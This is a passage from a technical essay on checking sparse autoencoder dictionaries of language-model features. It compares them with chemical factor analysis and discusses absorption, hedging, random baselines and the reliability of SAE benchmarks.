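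When both were limited to 5 active latents, the faulty SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and a dictionary containing the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting error against the number of active latents. In this range, such a plot would make the correct dictionary look worse.

A two-feature example shows why. Of 100 inputs, 40 contain only the feature (1, 0), 40 contain both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 20 contain neither. The SAE can activate only one latent per input. With the true directions, it misses one feature on 40 inputs, so the total squared error is 40. Replacing the first direction with a 60:40 mixture of the two features lowers the total to about 15. The directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) reconstruct every input exactly. This is the pattern of absorption, so a limit on active latents can produce absorption as well as hedging.

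Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, with too few active latents, training moves away from the true directions whenever features occur together. Their proof implies that features always mix positively. In their simulations, however, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. The difference is probably because the proof leaves out the SAE's constant offset.

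One proposal is to choose the number of active latents using the average absolute congruence between all pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become more alike and the average rises. In a simulation, the average was lowest at the true number. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply below about 200 active latents. These dictionaries also performed best at about 200 on a set of more than 100 classification tasks. Most public dictionaries use fewer than 100 active latents.

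The evidence that 200 is the right number is weaker than the evidence against very low numbers. On one layer of Gemma, the average hardly changed over a wide range. In *A is for Absorption*, single latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries recognised first letters best with 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best number varied by letter. The classification tasks at one of the layers combined 16 latents, so the others can make up for gaps in any one of them. The best setting therefore seems to depend on whether the analyst needs one good latent or a good group.

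Dictionaries become less stable across refits as the number of active latents rises, which seems to be a reason to use fewer. This may conflict less with the classification results than it appears to. In Gemma 2 2B, 200 active latents are 9 per cent of the 2,304 neurons in a layer, while the Pythia-70M dictionaries that were still fairly stable had 64 or 128 active latents for 512 neurons, or 12 to 25 per cent. Measuring stability and classification on the same dictionaries would show whether the two checks support different numbers of active latents.

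### What each check would reveal

Most entries in this table follow from the worked examples and haven't been tested on dictionaries with known faults.

| Failure | Residuals | New random starts | Deliberately different texts | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Get smaller | Can recur | Can recur | Compare with a smaller dictionary |
| Absorption | Can be zero | Can recur | Recurs if both texts contain the specific feature | Look for cases where the general latent should fire |
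| Hedging | Contain part of the missing feature | Can recur | Directions shift if the correlation changes | Enlarge the dictionary |
| Too few active latents | Smaller than for the true directions | Can recur | Directions shift if the correlation changes | Train with more active latents |

Absorption is the hardest to notice. Every refit favours sparse codes for the same pairs of features, so the same gap can appear each time. In the "short" example, the pairwise test gives 0 because the two latents are never active together, and both latents have the ideal alignment score of 1.

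Hedging can also persist across any number of new random starts, because the correlations in the text stay the same. Deliberately splitting the data so that these correlations differ can reveal it. Suppose the specific feature is present on 30 of the 40 tokens in a second collection, instead of 10. The best single direction moves from (0.96, 0.29) to (0.76, 0.65), and the congruence between the two directions is 0.92. The latent fails at a cut-off of 0.95 but passes at 0.7.

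### Does a correct number exist?

Chemists have the same doubt about natural water. About two thirds of the PARAFAC studies of natural organic matter published between 2003 and 2010 found fewer than seven factors, although such water presumably contains far more fluorophores. Murphy and colleagues attribute the low counts partly to small sample sizes and weak signals. On this explanation, the number of factors reflects how many signals the data can resolve, and better measurements could raise it.

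GPT-2 gives a rough idea of such a number for a language model. Across the 96 runs by Gerasimov and colleagues, many latents recurred nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few fell in between. The stable 52 per cent come to about 8,500 latents. The number of features in the network may differ, because a stable latent can be a mixture of features and a larger dictionary might resolve more of them. The unstable latents are easy to miss and hard to count, as faint fluorophores are.

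Water contains a definite number of substances, even if no one can resolve them all, but nobody knows whether a network contains a definite number of features. If several latents describe different directions in the same plane, the plane has two dimensions, but no particular number of latents is the correct one for describing it. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique and complete set of indivisible features exists.

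Even a correct average number of active latents might not suit every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that, at 750 active latents per token, some of Gemma's latents had become purer and others more mixed. They suspect this setting was too low for some latents and too high for others. SAEs that learn a separate threshold for each latent performed better at high settings, which supports this explanation.

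### Which result to trust

When two checks disagree, it helps to ask which error each can detect. A pass means little if the check could not have detected the error in question. After that, the choice depends on what the analyst wants to do:

| Purpose | Trust most | Give less weight to |
|---|---|---|
| Replace activations while preserving the network's behaviour | Prediction loss and residuals on new text | Recurrence of single latents |
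| Name a single latent | Recurrence across starts, texts and nearby dictionary sizes | Small differences in error |
| Detect every case of a concept | Missed cases in labelled examples | Error and recurrence |
| Steer the network or remove a concept | Side effects on correlated concepts | Error at a fixed number of active latents |

Steering with hedged latents needs particular care. If a latent for dogs also contains some of the directions for cats and birds, adding it to the activation pushes the network towards all three, a combination it may never have encountered.

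It is sensible to choose the number of active latents first, and to do so for a few dictionary sizes, because the right number depends on the size. In the simulation with 50 features, an SAE with only 25 latents did best with about 7.6 active latents instead of 11. It is safer to start with too many active latents and reduce them than to start with too few. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with 20 active latents and gradually reduced them to the correct 11, the SAE recovered the true features. When they started with 2 and increased them to 11, many latents remained wrong.

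The analyst can discard dictionary sizes at which the average congruence between decoder directions rises sharply, refit the rest, and compare them on the task itself. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes because the best size for classification varied across their eight datasets, and larger dictionaries were generally worse at removing one concept without disturbing others.

If a latent splits cleanly in the next larger dictionary, the analyst can keep its name and list the finer latents under it. If it survives but misses some cases, the analyst should either use it together with the latents that absorbed those cases or go back to the smaller dictionary and check the latent there for hedging.

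## Checking factors against independent knowledge

A factor can pass every statistical check and still be a mixture of two substances, because these checks compare a model only with its data and with other fits. Chemists therefore also use knowledge from outside the data by checking whether a spectrum is physically possible, comparing it with published spectra, and adding a known substance to a sample to see which factor responds. Each step has a counterpart for neural features, but a weaker one, because nobody can measure a pure feature by itself.

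### What a valid factor must look like

An excited molecule loses some energy before it emits light, so it emits at longer wavelengths than it absorbs. This difference is called the Stokes shift. Murphy and colleagues list four signs that a factor could be a single organic fluorophore in water:

- Its excitation and emission spectra usually overlap by less than 50 nanometres.
- Its emission spectrum has one distinct peak, although its excitation spectrum may have several.
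- If the excitation spectrum has neighbouring peaks, some excitation also occurs between them.
- Neither spectrum changes abruptly over a short range of wavelengths.

A five-factor model of the San Francisco Bay samples breaks all four rules. The rules are more useful for rejecting factors than for confirming them. Two equally bright, bell-shaped emission peaks with standard deviations of 20 nanometres add up to a single peak if their centres are less than 40 nanometres apart, so a factor that merges two substances can look like one. Some programs also let the analyst require a single peak during fitting, and in that case finding one is not evidence for the factor.

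There is no comparable list for decoder directions. Neurons have no natural order, so a direction has no peaks or smoothness to inspect, and its entries can be negative. A direction should lie where the activations vary, but this is a weak constraint because random directions can satisfy it too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze an SAE's decoder at random directions and trained the rest. The SAE explained 43 per cent of the variance when the directions were uniformly random, and 57 per cent when they were drawn to follow the covariance of the activations.

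A second weak constraint is that some latents in the later layers of a language model should activate on an idea that many different words can express. This applies to the dictionary as a whole, since a valid latent may respond to a single word.

### Libraries and independent references

OpenFluor is an online library of fluorescence spectra from published studies. Chemists use it to find earlier factors whose excitation and emission spectra are both highly congruent with those of their own factors. A match shows that the same spectrum has appeared in other samples, often measured on other instruments. However, many entries come from PARAFAC models, which may share mistakes. The spectrum of a pure substance is a stronger reference because measuring it requires no factor model.

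Public collections of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, such as Neuronpedia, are the nearest neural equivalent to a library of pure-substance spectra. An analyst can compare decoder directions with a published dictionary if both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network. Different networks have no common coordinates, so the analyst has to compare where the latents activate in the same text. But published dictionaries are often trained with the same method on similar web text, sometimes with the same random seed, and language models write most of their labels. Matching a published latent is therefore more like having another group refit the model than like comparing a factor with a pure substance.

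Some small networks do have independent references to check features against. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on 36 networks that solve equations from physics, such as those for heat flow and shock waves. They calculated quantities such as the slope of the solution from separate reference solutions and correlated these quantities with the latents. Calculating them from the network's own output would have been circular, because that output is a linear function of the last hidden layer.

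Each comparison was also repeated on untrained networks and on networks trained for other equations. One latent in the heat network had a correlation of 0.80 with the curvature of the solution, but the comparison networks produced correlations just as high. The best latent exceeded the 95th percentile of the comparison networks for only 13 of 25 quantities.

Patil and colleagues then recorded five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. In one network, ridge regression on the whole layer explained 99 per cent of the variance of the equation's diffusion term, against 15 per cent for the 95th percentile of the comparison networks. The best single latent had a correlation of 0.68 with the term's absolute size, against 0.52. The network had learned the term, but no single latent captured it nearly as well as the whole layer did. These SAEs had about 170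 of 512 latents active at a typical point, so they were much less sparse than those used for language.

### Adding a known substance

A chemist who thinks a factor represents a particular substance can test this by adding the substance to the sample. The factor's score should rise, and the other factors' scores should stay the same. Suppose the score is 30 in the original sample, 50 after adding 1 microgram per litre, and 70 after adding 2. Each added microgram per litre raises the score by 20, so the original sample contained 1.5 micrograms per litre.

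Adding a substance to some samples can also separate factors that the original data could not. If two fluorophores always occur in the ratio 2:1, their score columns are proportional, the k-rank of the score matrix is 1, and the factors can rotate. Adding only the first fluorophore to some of the samples changes the ratio there and raises the k-rank to 2. If the two fluorophores also differ in both their excitation and emission spectra, Kruskal's condition holds.

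The closest equivalent for neural networks is to change the text in a controlled way. To test a latent labelled "French", an analyst could translate the same sentences into French, Spanish and German. If the latent's average activation rises from 0.1 on the original sentences to 4.0 on the French and 3.8 on the Spanish, the label is too narrow. The test should include many kinds of French text, because absorption can keep a general latent from activating in particular cases. Text has no equivalent of micrograms per litre, so the size of the response is harder to interpret than in chemistry.

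Adding a direction to the activation gives an exact dose, but the test is circular if that direction is the latent's own decoder direction d. Adding αd raises the input to the latent's encoder unit by α(w · d), where w is its encoder weights, so the latent will respond whenever w · d is large enough, whether or not it represents anything in the network. The analyst can avoid this by using a direction obtained without the SAE, such as the difference between average activations on French and English text.

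Analysts can also change a latent and measure the network's response. Patil and colleagues removed individual latents and recorded where the solution changed. On average, 48 to 49 per cent of the change fell in the fifth of the domain where the matching physical quantity was largest, compared with 21 to 26 per cent for unrelated latents with the same overall effect on the output. These matched controls are important because removing any active latent changes the solution.

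The intervention is more informative at earlier layers, where the change passes through further nonlinear steps. At the last hidden layer of these networks, the map of changes is exactly the latent's activation map multiplied by a constant, so the intervention only repeats the correlation test.

RAVEL is a common intervention test for language models. It replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the network now places the city in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages how often the edit changes the target fact and how often it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. RAVEL also trains a mask to choose which latents to replace, so a group of latents can score well even if none of them is labeled correctly.

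### Plausible explanations of random networks

Researchers usually label latents automatically. A language model reads the passages that most activate a latent and writes an explanation, and a second prompt is used to score how well the explanation predicts where the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations score highly only when the network has been trained.

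Researchers trained TopK SAEs on Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these networks with random weights. In a further control, they replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. They scored 100 latents from each SAE. On the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the scores for the noise control were close to chance.

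A simple calculation shows how a random network can produce interpretable latents. Suppose the input vectors are x = Dz, where z is a sparse code and the columns of D are directions for different words. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The code stays the same and only the dictionary changes, so an SAE may still find a latent for each word. Real networks also have nonlinear layers, but in toy experiments the outputs of small random networks still looked sparse. The noise control scores low because it removes the consistent link between a word and its vector.

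One latent from an untrained network responded to the word "papers" and had a sensible explanation about written documents. Another, from a randomised network, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation described people or entities with authority. Latents at every depth of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still matched their explanations well.

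The result is less general than the title suggests. Random versions of the smallest Pythia networks scored lower than the trained versions, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess networks in which trained networks were clearly better. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active per token. In one version the decoder stayed frozen at its random start, and in another the encoder did. A "soft-frozen" decoder could move, but each direction had to keep a congruence of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs:

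| Dictionary | Variance explained | Classification, one latent | Classification, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for automatic explanations, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure in the table, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs relies on choosing the best baseline for each measure. Across all the layers and networks they tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on classification with one latent, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

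The baselines are also less random than they sound. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, and the explanation and classification scores depend only on when latents are active. A soft-frozen direction can learn a good deal as well. If s is its random start and f is a feature direction at right angles to s, the direction

d = 0.8s + 0.6f

satisfies the constraint and has a congruence of 0.6 with f. Between random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation of the congruence is only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a random start is almost certain not to lie within 0.8 of any given feature, but a latent doesn't have to be that close to carry information about it. Even their strictest limit, 0.95, allows a congruence of 0.31.

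The frozen encoder is a cleaner test of whether activation patterns have to be learned. About 30 per cent of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, and its best single latents classified text with 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With more than 70,000 latents, some will fit a concept by chance. A score of 0.72 is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, and the margin over a random baseline is better evidence.

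### Synthetic data with known features

The true features are known for synthetic activations, unlike those from language models. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and active latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. The TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so the BatchTopK SAE failed because of how it was trained. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features.

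*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 features active at a time. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its general one is. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting features. Classifiers trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the activations contained most of the information the SAEs missed.

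Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the smallest residuals but recovered the features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

Part of the shortfall in all the designs is expected, because a narrow dictionary merges correlated features, an effect called hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this as a problem for SAEs to solve, not as a flaw in the test. The test's more serious limit is that every synthetic feature is a linear direction by construction, which may not be true of features in a language model. A design that fails the test is unlikely to work on a real network, but passing is weaker evidence that a design will work.

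### Testing the benchmarks

SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests, includes classification using a few latents, automatic explanations, RAVEL and two tests that remove latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked these tests by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking their scores during training, and comparing their scores with the ground truth on 35 synthetic SAEs.

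The two removal tests were poor measures of dictionary quality. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, and measures how well removing latents corrects the bias. At the standard setting, a dictionary made of the true features and their exact activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents, better dictionaries tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing latents damages one classifier without damaging related ones. At its standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation with true dictionary quality, and when it removed 50 or more latents, its scores fell during training. Researchers have used both tests to compare SAE designs, and those comparisons deserve little weight.

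Classification was more reliable, and its scores generally rose with the congruence between learned and true directions. But a poor dictionary can still score almost perfectly. With 16 latents, almost every synthetic SAE detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, even though the average congruence ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Repeated runs show how large a difference must be to stand out from noise. For the standard classification test on one Gemma dictionary, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 with one latent, or 0.012 with five. In the table above, the gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder is about 0.03 with one latent and 0.05 with five. The five-latent test therefore separates them better, although differences between training seeds add further noise. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and lowers the one-latent threshold to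 0.004.

Small design changes remain hard to judge. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures separated the variants more clearly than expected by chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Chanin couldn't check scores for automatic explanations or RAVEL against ground truth, because synthetic features have no verbal meaning and RAVEL requires a real language model. It is therefore still unknown whether these two scores track correct features.

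### What can still be wrong

Suppose that all the French documents in a text collection are legal contracts, and that it contains no other legal contracts. The network represents French by the direction (1, 0) and contracts by (0, 1), so its activation on each of these documents is (1, 1). An SAE can represent both features with one latent along (0.71, 0.71). The residual is zero, no contributions cancel each other, and training finds the same latent with every seed and on any half of the collection. The label "French" also perfectly predicts where the latent is active.

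The mistake shows up in new text that contains only one of the two concepts. An everyday French conversation has the activation (1, 0), so the latent is active at half its usual strength and leaves a residual of length 0.71. An English contract gives the same result. This controlled text separates the two concepts, just as adding one of two fluorophores that always occur together separates the pair.

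A latent can also be pure and correctly labelled but irrelevant to what the network does. The latent for "papers" in the untrained network represents a real property of the input, but that network has not learned to use it. In a trained network, the analyst can test whether a latent is relevant by removing it and comparing the effect with that of removing matched controls.

A dictionary can lack a feature. Checks on individual latents can't detect this, and if the missing feature is rare, it adds little to the total residual. The analyst can look for such gaps by listing concepts before inspecting the dictionary, writing text that contains each one, and checking whether any latent responds to it.
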